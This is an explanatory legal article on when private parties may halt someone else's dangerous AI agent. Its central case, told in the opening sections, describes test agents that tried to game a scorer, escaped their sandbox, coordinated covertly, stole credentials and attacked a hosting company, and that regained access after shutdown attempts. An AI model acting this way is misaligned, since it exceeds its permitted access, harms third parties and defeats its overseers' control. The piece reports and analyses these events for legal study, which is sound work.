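# Liability shields for private parties who take emergency action against dangerous AI systems

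## Stopping an AI system that belongs to someone else

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other computer systems with little human supervision. If an agent starts doing harm, its operator, the person or firm that runs it and answers for it, is the natural party to stop it. But operators do not always notice the harm, and some cannot or will not act in time. Another private party may then be able to stop the agent, such as its host (the cloud provider, data centre or model-hosting service whose infrastructure it runs on), the company under attack, or a researcher who has found a way to switch it off. An intervener is a private party that takes emergency action, which means halting, restricting or disconnecting someone else's AI system while that system appears to be causing serious harm or about to cause it. The intervener may be sued or prosecuted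 for doing so. A liability shield is any rule that protects the intervener from some or all of those consequences.

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous technology, Perez (2026) notes that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems. Someone who intervenes in the United States therefore has to seek protection under older rules on necessity, contract, statutory immunity and official authority.

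### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The best-documented case began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. Many of the tasks had no solution of the required kind, and some agents looked for ways to cheat the scoring. On 8 July they began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all of them could reach, and they exploited a flaw in it to get out to the internet. The next day they took control of a code-testing application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as their base. They eventually targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to find out how the scorer worked.

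Two investigations came out on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' own messages. They found that on 10 July one agent came across working Hugging Face credentials on the web and posted them for the others. At about 04:40 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return private files, including production credentials. By about 16:00 another agent was running commands there. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from a single worker process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.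 They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face, not the agents' operator, discovered the intrusion. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts connected the signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. Several layers of the company's defences had raised alerts earlier, but nothing connected them while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later, fuller account. On 13 July the security team cut off the agents' network access, revoked the stolen credentials and asked Modal to shut the agents out of the launchpad.

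At that point Hugging Face did not know whose system had attacked it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without that information. Its notice of 16 July left open whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. Commercial models had refused to help with the forensic work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

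OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company took Artifactory offline after the agents had overloaded it, then resumed cyber testing two days later. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored until 20 July, a week after the lockout, when they were responding to a new alert on their own network. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

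The lockout's effect is less clear than the first accounts implied. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face therefore shut out only the agents that remained. Its action still mattered, since some of those agents were trying to use its systems when they lost access.

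Published figures vary widely, mostly because sources count different things. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026), a July report on a bill to let the government order AI shutdowns, the AI Kill Switch Act, described a single model that had broken out. The August investigations superseded that account, finding that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with its cyber safeguards off.

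The durations start from different events. Hugging Face's timeline, summarized in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days, and includes the work on the launchpad. The time from the first file taken off a Hugging Face server to the last recorded action is a little under two and a half days. The six days in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) seem to run from the message board's start on 8 July to the lockout on 13 July.

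The first notice reported "more than 17,000" events. Reconstruction later put the count at about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July. The true total is probably higher, because this count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. The 70,000 messages and files that Wijk and colleagues counted are separate from these actions. The agents exchanged them inside OpenAI's own package store, where Hugging Face could not see them.

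Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Six places to halt an agent

Switching off an agent is harder than it sounds because an agent has at least two working parts. The model produces text, and a separate program carries out the instructions in that text, using whatever accounts, keys and connections the program holds. The two usually run on different servers, often belonging to different firms. Perez identifies six places where someone can halt the agent.

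| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there may leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and outside services | Operator | A program that retries, or finds another tool or route |
| The program's server | Operator or cloud host | A model still available to others, and a program that can restart elsewhere |
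| The model's servers | Model provider | A running program with requests already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems, and possibly damaged logs |

Stopping a system at any of the six sites also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records. Perez adds that the July incident exposed a site missing from the list, the channel the agents used to communicate with one another.

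Hugging Face controlled none of the sites where the agents themselves could be stopped. It could remove the scripts they had planted on its machines and refuse the requests they sent through their tools. The transcripts show that such refusals don't necessarily stop an agent. One agent thought the resulting error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another, whose key for a code-hosting service had expired, considered making a new one. Both were still running on OpenAI's infrastructure, with their tasks unfinished.

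OpenAI had far more control than an intervener with access to one site would have, and it still needed several attempts to stop the agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key and forging code that the earlier activity had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. An intervener with access to one site would probably do worse. It may well stop the harm to itself or its customers, which can be reason enough to act, but it will rarely know whether the agent has stopped.

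The people able to stop an AI system also tend not to be the ones with the authority to do so. The party that sees the danger first may have no control over the system and no right to interfere with it. Perez's review of some 1,400 reported AI incidents kept a subset for analysis and found no stop in about four-fifths of that subset.

### Host, victim and outsider

Interveners differ in how close they stand to the system, and most of the law turns on that distance.

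The host is the party closest to the AI system, because it owns or controls the equipment, usually has a contract with the customer using it, and can suspend an account without accessing anyone else's machine. Modal was in this position, although its customer was not OpenAI, which operated the agents. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had put an application on the public internet that was designed to run code submitted by anyone, without authentication. The agents' commands ran inside that customer's container, and Modal's platform was not breached. Shutting down the container would therefore have affected a customer who was perhaps careless but had not attacked anybody. Hosts will often have to decide whether to shut down a customer in this situation, because agents that need an intermediate machine can use one that belongs to someone else.

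The victim sees the harm directly and has the strongest claim to act, but may know little about its source. To Hugging Face, the attack appeared to come from the Modal container. If the company had struck back at the container, it would have hit Modal's customer and left OpenAI's agents free to find another place to attack from.

An outsider has no contract to rely on, as a host does, and has not been injured, as a victim has. The outsider might be a security researcher who finds a flaw in an agent's control channel, or a volunteer who discovers that the agent obeys strangers. Perez describes an agent of the second kind, which shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. The operator would at first see the same thing whether a well-meaning outsider used this trick to stop a dangerous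 agent or a vandal used it on a harmless one.

One company can hold two of these positions at once. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's compromised workers through a public dataset on the company's platform, so it could act as host when it closed that channel and as victim when it defended its servers.

### Refusing service, blocking traffic, entering a machine

The legal risk also depends on what the intervener does. An intervener can refuse a service it provides, as when a host suspends an account or a model provider stops answering requests. If a customer says the suspension was unjustified, the claim will likely be for breach of contract. An intervener can also block traffic by rejecting connections at the edge of its own network or cancelling keys to its own systems, as Hugging Face did on 13 July. Strangers have little ground to complain about this, but legitimate users caught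 by the block may have some.

Computer-crime statutes start to apply when a party logs in to a computer outside its own network, runs a command on it or deletes files from it, even if its only purpose is to stop an attack. This is usually called hack-back. If Hugging Face had sent a shutdown command into the launchpad instead of calling Modal, it would have been acting inside a container that belonged to Modal's customer, on equipment Modal controlled, against agents that belonged to OpenAI. It did not yet know that OpenAI was involved.

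The line can be hard to draw. During what it called its "counter-intervention", Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad, which made the later reconstruction possible. If Modal or its customer agreed, this was ordinary cooperation between firms. Without that consent, copying files out of someone else's container would be a form of entry, even if the files were useful.

### Four forms of liability shield

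A host that is warned of an attack coming from its servers might shut down the wrong customer's application. The customer might then lose a day's business and sue. Four kinds of rule might help the host at different stages of the dispute.

An immunity bars the claim, ideally early in the case. Judges have immunity, so a losing litigant cannot sue them for damages over a ruling, even a bad one. If an immunity covered the host's mistake, the host could ask the court to dismiss the suit before the expense of a trial, and the customer would bear the loss.

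A defence is a justification that the intervener must plead and prove after being sued or charged. A man sued for punching an attacker, for example, wins if the court accepts his evidence that he acted in self-defence. The host would likewise have to show that its action was justified given what it knew at the time. It might win completely, but only after two years of litigation and large legal fees. A defence is therefore much less reassuring than an immunity to a company deciding in an emergency whether to shut a system down, even where both would lead to the same verdict.

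A safe harbour protects those who have met conditions listed in advance. Under American copyright law, for example, an online service does not owe damages for what its users posted if it promptly removes infringing material after a proper notice and meets the statute's other conditions. A safe harbour for emergency action might require the host to check the warning, keep the logs and tell the customer within a fixed time. The host would then have a rough idea, before acting, of whether it would be liable, provided people can meet the conditions in an emergency.

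An indemnity is a promise by someone else to pay what a court orders the intervener to pay, as when a city covers a damages award against one of its police officers. A host that shut down a customer's application by mistake would still lose the lawsuit, but someone else, often the state, would compensate the customer. An indemnity does not protect against criminal charges, so it is of limited use to an intervener who entered someone else's machine.

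## What an intervener can be sued or prosecuted for

The main American law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and people who suffer damage or loss from a violation can sometimes sue. The Act has no exception for a private party who enters a machine to stop an attack. An essay by Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, says the prevailing view is that private hack-back is prohibited outright, but that it is uncertain how fully the Act applies to such cases. An intervener may also face state tort and contract claims, some for actions that don't involve a break-in.

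### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Act covers "protected computers", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The definition in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad if its use affects American commerce. Four of the Act's offences matter most to interveners.

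| Provision | What the person does | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program, information, code or command that causes damage | Intent | 1 year, or 10 with a listed harm |
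| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage | Recklessness | 1 year, or 5 with a listed harm |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss | None | 1 year |

The listed harms are a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, impaired medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to ten or more computers within a year, and damage to a federal computer used for justice, defence or national security. An intervener who recklessly causes a death by sending a damaging command can be sentenced to life in prison.

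Authorisation normally comes from whoever controls the computer. A victim has authorisation on its own network and a host has it on its own equipment, but an outsider has no authorisation on an operator's server. Courts interpret "access" very broadly, according to Aspen Digital, so even a brief login to look around is risky. Only obtaining information is usually a misdemeanour. The maximum sentence rises to five years if the motive is commercial advantage or private financial gain, which could apply to a security firm that a client pays to intervene.

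The main difficulty for anyone trying to stop an AI agent is how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines "damage", which covers any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Stopping a program makes it unavailable, so on a plain reading an intervener who sends a shutdown command to someone else's server intends damage, even if the operator can restart the agent a minute later. Subsection (a)(5)(A) applies even if the intervener never accessed the server, as long as the command caused the damage and the intervener had no authorisation to cause it.

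Intent may be easier to establish than an intervener would expect. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law-firm alert on the July incidents, cites two cases. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. *United States v. Morris* (1991) upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military machines without further direction from him. An intervener who released a countermeasure that spread between infected servers would be in a similar position.

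Loss is separate from damage. It means any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system, plus revenue lost while service was interrupted. Losses that reach $5,000 can turn a damage offence into a felony and are the usual ground for a civil suit, but misdemeanour charges do not require them. A few days of a forensic consultant's time could exceed that amount.

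Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue, provided the conduct involved one of the listed harms. Damage to ten computers counts as one of those harms only in a criminal case. The plaintiff can seek compensation and an injunction, and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. If the $5,000 loss is the only listed harm, the plaintiff can recover only economic damages.

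Section 1030(f) exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by federal, state or local law-enforcement agencies and by US intelligence agencies. A company's response to an attack does not become FBI activity just because the company reported the attack to the FBI. Aspen Digital suggests that agencies could arguably use the subsection to deputise private security firms, or to authorise them to trace intrusions and take some countermeasures. An intervener relying on that argument would want the agency's written authorisation before acting.

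Some scholars favour reading the whole statute narrowly. Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Aspen Digital cites, has argued that its language is so broad that judges may have to read it narrowly to keep it from being unconstitutionally vague. Others invoke the rule of lenity, which gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt when a criminal statute is ambiguous. Both arguments might help someone who planted a tracking beacon in a file that an attacker then stole. They would be less helpful to someone who logged in and deleted data, because the statute is fairly clear about that.

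### Authorised access after Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction 6–3 on 3 June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his corrupt reason for using it did not make his access a federal crime. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) describes this as a "gates-up-or-down" approach, in which a user either has access to part of a system or does not.

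The ruling helps insiders. A cloud engineer with administrator rights over a server does not commit an access offence by using those rights to look at a customer's agent, even if the employer would disapprove of the reason. The offences of reckless damage and damage with loss apply only to people who had no authorisation to enter the computer. But intentional damage is an offence even when the access was authorised, so the engineer could still be charged for deleting the agent without permission.

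*Van Buren* gives outsiders no such help. Aspen Digital infers from the decision that a good purpose is unlikely to make forbidden access lawful, since a bad purpose does not make permitted access unlawful. The Court also left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can be a term in a contract. A Lawfare analysis points to a footnote suggesting that the test may rest on authentication, meaning whether the user's credentials let them past the gate. That test would not settle the case of someone who finds a working password that belongs to another person. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of David Nosal, whose associates got into his former employer's database with a current employee's login, and nothing in *Van Buren* suggests that using a password found on the web would be any more lawful.

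An agent that takes orders from anyone is a harder case, because there may be no access restriction to bypass. The same appeals court reasoned in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to web pages open to the public. An operator would argue that forgetting to lock a control panel is different from publishing a web page.

### Property, contract and negligence claims

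The operator could also sue for trespass to chattels, an older tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. Courts began applying it to computers in the 1990s. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California barred an auction-comparison site from using automated programs to search eBay's pages, partly because of the load on eBay's computers if other companies did the same.

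In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that electronic contact with a computer is trespass to chattels only if it damages the computer or impairs its functioning. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 staff addresses over 21 months. Intel lost work time to the messages and its attempts to block them, but its computers ran normally, so its claim failed. The court distinguished earlier cases in which bulk email had used up an internet provider's storage and processing power.

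*Hamidi* protects an intervener who only looks or asks. A later California decision, summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, applied it to defendants accused of copying confidential legal and medical files without permission. The plaintiffs had no trespass claim because they could still use the files as before. On that reasoning, Hugging Face would probably not have committed this tort in California if it had copied the agents' logs from Modal's customer without consent, although it might still have violated subsection (a)(2)(C) of the federal Act. An intervener who stops an agent is more exposed under *Hamidi*, because the intervener meant to impair how the system functions.

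Conversion is a more serious tort than trespass to chattels. It covers interference so great that the defendant should pay the full value of the property. Deleting the only copy of an agent's working memory might qualify, but pausing the agent for an hour would not. Courts in different states disagree about whether conversion applies to files that exist only as data.

An operator may also claim that the intervener disrupted its contracts with customers. It would generally have to show that the intervener knew of a contract and acted intentionally to disrupt it, and that the disruption caused a loss. The claim does not require an intrusion. The *Hamidi* court mentions a 1942 case in which the defendant got a man dismissed by making false statements about him to his employer. A company could face a similar claim if it falsely told a host that a competitor's agent was dangerous in the hope of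 getting the agent suspended.

Claims by bystanders are the hardest to predict. If the agent also scheduled deliveries for a pharmacy, the pharmacy and its patients might sue the intervener for negligence. American courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss from people who had no contract with the defendant, but they are much more willing to hear claims for physical injury. Stopping a system that doses patients is therefore a greater legal risk than stopping one that sends invoices.

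### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The best available test of liability for a protective measure that causes an outage is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, though the case doesn't involve AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, the software its customers run to detect attacks, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights and sued in Georgia for $500 million.

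On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to proceed. The most important surviving claim is gross negligence, meaning conduct that falls far below the ordinary standard of care. According to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), the judge relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. She also cited the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

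Delta can also pursue a claim of computer trespass. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike maintains that it had authorisation. Reports differ on whether any fraud claim survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* lists fraud among the dismissed claims, along with product liability and deceptive business practices. The Star reports that a narrower fraud claim survived, about a promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Both may be partly right, since a judge can dismiss some fraud allegations and keep others.

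Delta may recover far less than it wants. According to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the companies' contract will cap any damages, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to recover at most "single-digit millions of dollars". If Delta proves gross negligence, the cap may not hold, because courts often refuse to let a grossly negligent party rely on one. The May 2025 order is still the latest reported ruling, and it settles little because, under Georgia's permissive standard, a judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail.

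Passengers have so far had less success in court than Delta. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed a class action by travellers whose flights the outage had disrupted, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The court held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. That ground applies only to airlines, so the ruling would not protect an intervener whose mistake cut off service to the customers of a bank or a pharmacy.

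CrowdStrike is defending a trespass claim over one update, even though it had a contract with Delta and permission to have its software on Delta's machines. A stranger who sent a stop command would have neither that permission nor the cap on damages. But CrowdStrike's update was routine, and the company had time to test it. Someone with ten minutes to stop an attack could reasonably say there was no time for a test, but a firm that had built an automated stopping tool months earlier and never tested it could not.

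### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British law is stricter in some respects. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person obtained information, though they would under subsection (a)(2)(C) of the American statute. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Temporary impairment counts, so pausing an agent could be an offence, as could deleting it. The Act has no loss threshold. It also creates no private right to sue, so an operator would have to rely on ordinary claims in tort and contract.

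According to a Computer Weekly timeline, campaigners have argued since January 2020 that the Act risks criminalising security professionals. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities. One clause MPs then proposed for a cybersecurity bill, debated in committee on 24 February, would have required ministers to review within a year whether the section 1 offence needed such a defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News* reports that the clause's supporters withdrew it after assurances from the minister.

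The government announced its reform in the King's Speech in May 2026. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop when they found a vulnerability, without checking that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would have to do the work personally, and the proposals did not address researchers who use AI agents.

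The proposed reform would not protect someone who stopped an attacking agent by entering its server, since accessing an attacker's systems would remain a crime. Officials reportedly worry that a broader defence would give cover to criminals. When one researcher told a senior police officer about having entered a criminal's network, the officer replied that prosecutors would take the public interest into account. That assurance is of little use to a company seeking insurance or instructing its staff. In July 2026 the reform was still awaiting a National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, so the offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 continue to apply without the new defence.

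### An agent attacking a hospital

Suppose an AI agent on a rented cloud server in the United States has used a leaked staff login to break into a hospital's network and has begun to encrypt patient records. The agent's operator is a small company that nobody can reach. The hospital, the cloud host and a volunteer security researcher each consider what they can do.

The hospital can block traffic from the server at its own firewall. This accesses nobody else's computer, and any impairment affects only the availability of systems the hospital controls. Aspen Digital considers such defensive measures permissible so long as they stay within the defender's own systems and data. The remaining risk is blocking too much. If the hospital rejects every connection from that cloud provider, it may cut off a home-monitoring service that runs on the same provider, and a patient harmed as a result could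 sue for negligence. It is uncertain how much checking a court would expect during an attack. Aspen Digital thinks that flooding the agent's server with traffic, by contrast, would likely violate the Act.

The host decides whether to suspend the account. Suspension makes the agent unavailable, which is damage under the statute, but the host is acting on its own equipment and will usually have a contractual right to suspend, which makes the damage authorised. A host that misjudged its rights could face a contract claim, and it is unsettled whether it would also have caused damage "without authorization". Suspension is easier to defend than deletion because the host can reverse it. The hospital takes little legal risk by asking the host to act, provided that its report is true.

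The consequences of revoking a credential depend on whose it is and how the intervener revokes it. The hospital can reset the leaked staff login without meeting any element of the offence, because the login belongs to its own system. If the researcher finds the operator's cloud key on a public website and reports it to the cloud provider, which then cancels it, the researcher has accessed nothing. Using the key to sign in and cancel it would probably be access without authorisation, because having a working key does not give the researcher permission to use it. The cancellation would also be intentional damage if it shut down programs that relied on the key. The operator could sue under section 1030(g) if that outage cost it at least $5,000, which could happen quickly if its other customers depended on the same key. It would be risky for the researcher to rely on the defence that the operator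 invited people to disable the key by leaking it.

Feeding the agent text meant to make it stop raises the least settled questions. The hospital might put a file on its own server telling any AI system that reads it to end its task. Subsection (a)(5)(A) covers sending "information" as well as code, and an agent that stops has become unavailable to its operator. The hospital could deny that it "knowingly" caused a transmission, because the agent retrieved the file itself. Aspen Digital describes a similar argument for beacons and booby traps that an attacker carries off, but still rates a trap that wipes the attacker's computer as likely impermissible. The hospital could also argue that the agent worked as designed, since its operator built it to read and act on text from strangers. *Hamidi* offers some support, because Hamidi's emails left Intel's computers working as intended, although those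 emails did not switch anything off.

Asking an agent only to stop is legally much safer than telling it to delete files or reveal passwords, and obtaining passwords that way could also count as unauthorised access. The agent might also cause unwanted damage, for instance by wiping the operator's database. The hospital would not have intended that damage, and the offence of reckless damage requires it to have accessed the operator's computer. It is unsettled whether exchanging text with an agent counts as access. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system, rather than a person, causes an intrusion. Much the same problem would arise if an AI system caused damage after reading an intervener's message.

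Logging in to delete the agent meets nearly every element of the offence. The researcher would access the server without authorisation, obtain information by looking through its files, and send a command intended to destroy a program. Restoration costs and lost revenue could easily reach $5,000, exposing the researcher to a civil suit and up to ten years in prison. The researcher would also face claims for trespass to chattels and perhaps conversion, and, if the server were in London, liability under sections 1 and 3 of the Computer Misuse Act. Deletion could also harm the hospital, which might never recover its encrypted patient records if the agent's files held the only key. Whether a court would excuse the researcher on grounds of necessity is untested.

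### The operator's own fault

An operator that let its agent attack a hospital could still sue the researcher who stopped the attack. The offences depend on what the intervener did, what they intended and whether they had permission. An owner who misuses a computer still has the right to decide who may enter it. The hospital may have a strong claim against the operator, but winning it would not give the researcher permission to log in.

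The operator may even be harder to hold liable under the federal Act than the intervener. Cohen and colleagues think a company could be liable for reckless damage if it ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet. The theory is plausible, but the recklessness standard applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a company whose agent escaped will argue that it never intended the agent to enter anyone's computer. A researcher who logs in to delete the agent can't make that argument, because the researcher intended the access. Section 1030(g) also bars suits against the operator for negligent software design.

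Sometimes the property belongs to someone other than the party at fault. For example, OpenAI's fault would not have been a defense to a claim by Modal's customer, whose application the agents had taken over.

The operator's fault can still matter in practice. In a negligence case, a court in most states would reduce the operator's damages to reflect its own carelessness. An operator may also prefer not to sue, since litigation could force it to hand over records of what its agent did. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, and the Justice Department has a policy against charging good-faith security research, although it does not bind private plaintiffs. But federal priorities could work against an intervener who uses AI to respond. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally.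 Cohen and colleagues read it as a warning to companies whose agents attack others, but its wording would also cover a victim whose agent broke into the attacker's server.

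## Necessity and self-help in the common law

The common law mainly uses the defence of necessity to decide when a person may damage someone else's property in an emergency. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan, 2007) explains that the act must protect something worth at least as much as what it harms.

The rules depend on who was in danger. Public necessity applies to a danger to the community, and the person who acts usually owes nothing to the owner of the damaged property. Private necessity applies to a danger to particular people or their property. It makes the act lawful, but the person who acts usually has to pay for the damage.

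### Public necessity

On 24 December 1849 a fire was spreading through San Francisco. John Geary, the town's chief magistrate, had Pascal Surocco's house blown up to stop it. The owners were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more of them. They sued, and the trial court awarded them $7,500.

In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California reversed a judgment for the owners of a house that had been destroyed to stop a fire. It held that someone who destroys a building in good faith and under apparent necessity to stop a fire is not liable for the loss. The fire had burned past the site within minutes, so the owners would have lost the house anyway. They could not recover the value of their goods either, because waiting for them to empty the house might have made the demolition useless.

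The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, sets out the public necessity rule in section 196 for entering land and in section 262 for taking or destroying movable property. Both sections protect private individuals as well as officials. The actor must reasonably believe that the act is necessary to avert a public disaster, such as a fire, flood or epidemic. According to Cohan, courts have not settled how many people must be in danger before the necessity counts as public.

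A person who acts too soon can lose some of this protection. In 1844 the mayor of Macon, Georgia, had a building blown up about an hour before a fire would have reached the building next door. The state's highest court ordered a new trial so that a jury could value the goods the owner might have saved in that hour.

### Private necessity

In November 1904 a storm caught Sylvester Ploof's sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children aboard. He tied up at a private dock, but the dock owner's servant cast the boat off, and the storm wrecked it and injured the family. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Supreme Court of Vermont held that, on these alleged facts, necessity made the mooring lawful and the dock owner could be liable for untying the boat. By the same reasoning, an operator that restarted its AI agent after someone else justifiably shut it down might have to pay for the resulting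 harm.

*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) decided who pays for damage to the dock, which *Ploof* had not addressed. A ship had finished unloading at Duluth, Minnesota, in a 50-mile-an-hour wind, and its crew kept it tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship by keeping it where it damaged the dock. Two judges dissented because they thought a dock owner who lets ships moor accepts the risk of storm damage.

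Section 197 of the Restatement covers private necessity for land, and section 263 covers it for movable property. Under an exception in section 197, the actor does not have to pay for damage if the owner's own wrongdoing or carelessness caused the danger. *Vincent* likewise distinguished cases in which the plaintiff's property was itself the threat. If a court applied the same exception to computers, a hospital that disabled an AI agent attacking it would owe nothing to an operator whose carelessness caused the attack.

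The owner of a hijacked machine is in a different position. If Hugging Face had protected itself by disabling the Modal customer's application that the agents had taken over, it would probably have owed the customer compensation under *Vincent*. Hugging Face could have replied that the customer had been careless to let anyone run code without authentication.

American courts separate public from private necessity more sharply than English or Canadian courts do. Sussmann, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, attributes this to the weaker protection that private necessity gives in the United States. UBC Wiki's *Torts/Necessity* treats it as uncertain whether private necessity is a defence at all in England and Canada.

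### The Lord Mayor and the fire of 1666

*Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), a Pennsylvania case about property seized during the Revolutionary War, contains what may be the oldest argument for a liability shield. Chief Justice Thomas McKean recalled that during the fire of 1666, the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down or to let anyone remove the belongings of lawyers who were away on circuit. According to McKean, the mayor feared a suit for trespass, "and in consequence of this conduct, half that great city was burnt".

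The evidence for the story is weak. McKean was writing 122 years after the fire and took the story from a history by the Earl of Clarendon, who was Lord Chancellor in 1666. But Samuel Pepys, who on the first day brought the mayor the king's order to pull houses down, wrote in his diary that the mayor said he was already doing so and that the fire was spreading faster than he could pull them down. The accounts could both be true if the mayor hesitated at first. Showing that his hesitation caused the loss of half the city is much harder.

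McKean called the mayor's conduct "folly" because the law already allowed people to pull down houses to stop a fire. If the story is true, the mayor had a good defence and was still afraid to act. That could mean he needed better legal advice, or that a defence is not enough reassurance in an emergency.

### Nuisances and dangerous dogs

The common law also lets people stop some dangers at their source. A nuisance is a condition or activity that unreasonably interferes with other people's property or with the public, and abating it means ending it. *Surocco* described a burning house, and nearby houses that could spread the flames, as nuisances that others may lawfully abate. A hijacked server resembles one of those nearby houses because it carries the attack to others even though its owner may have done nothing wrong.

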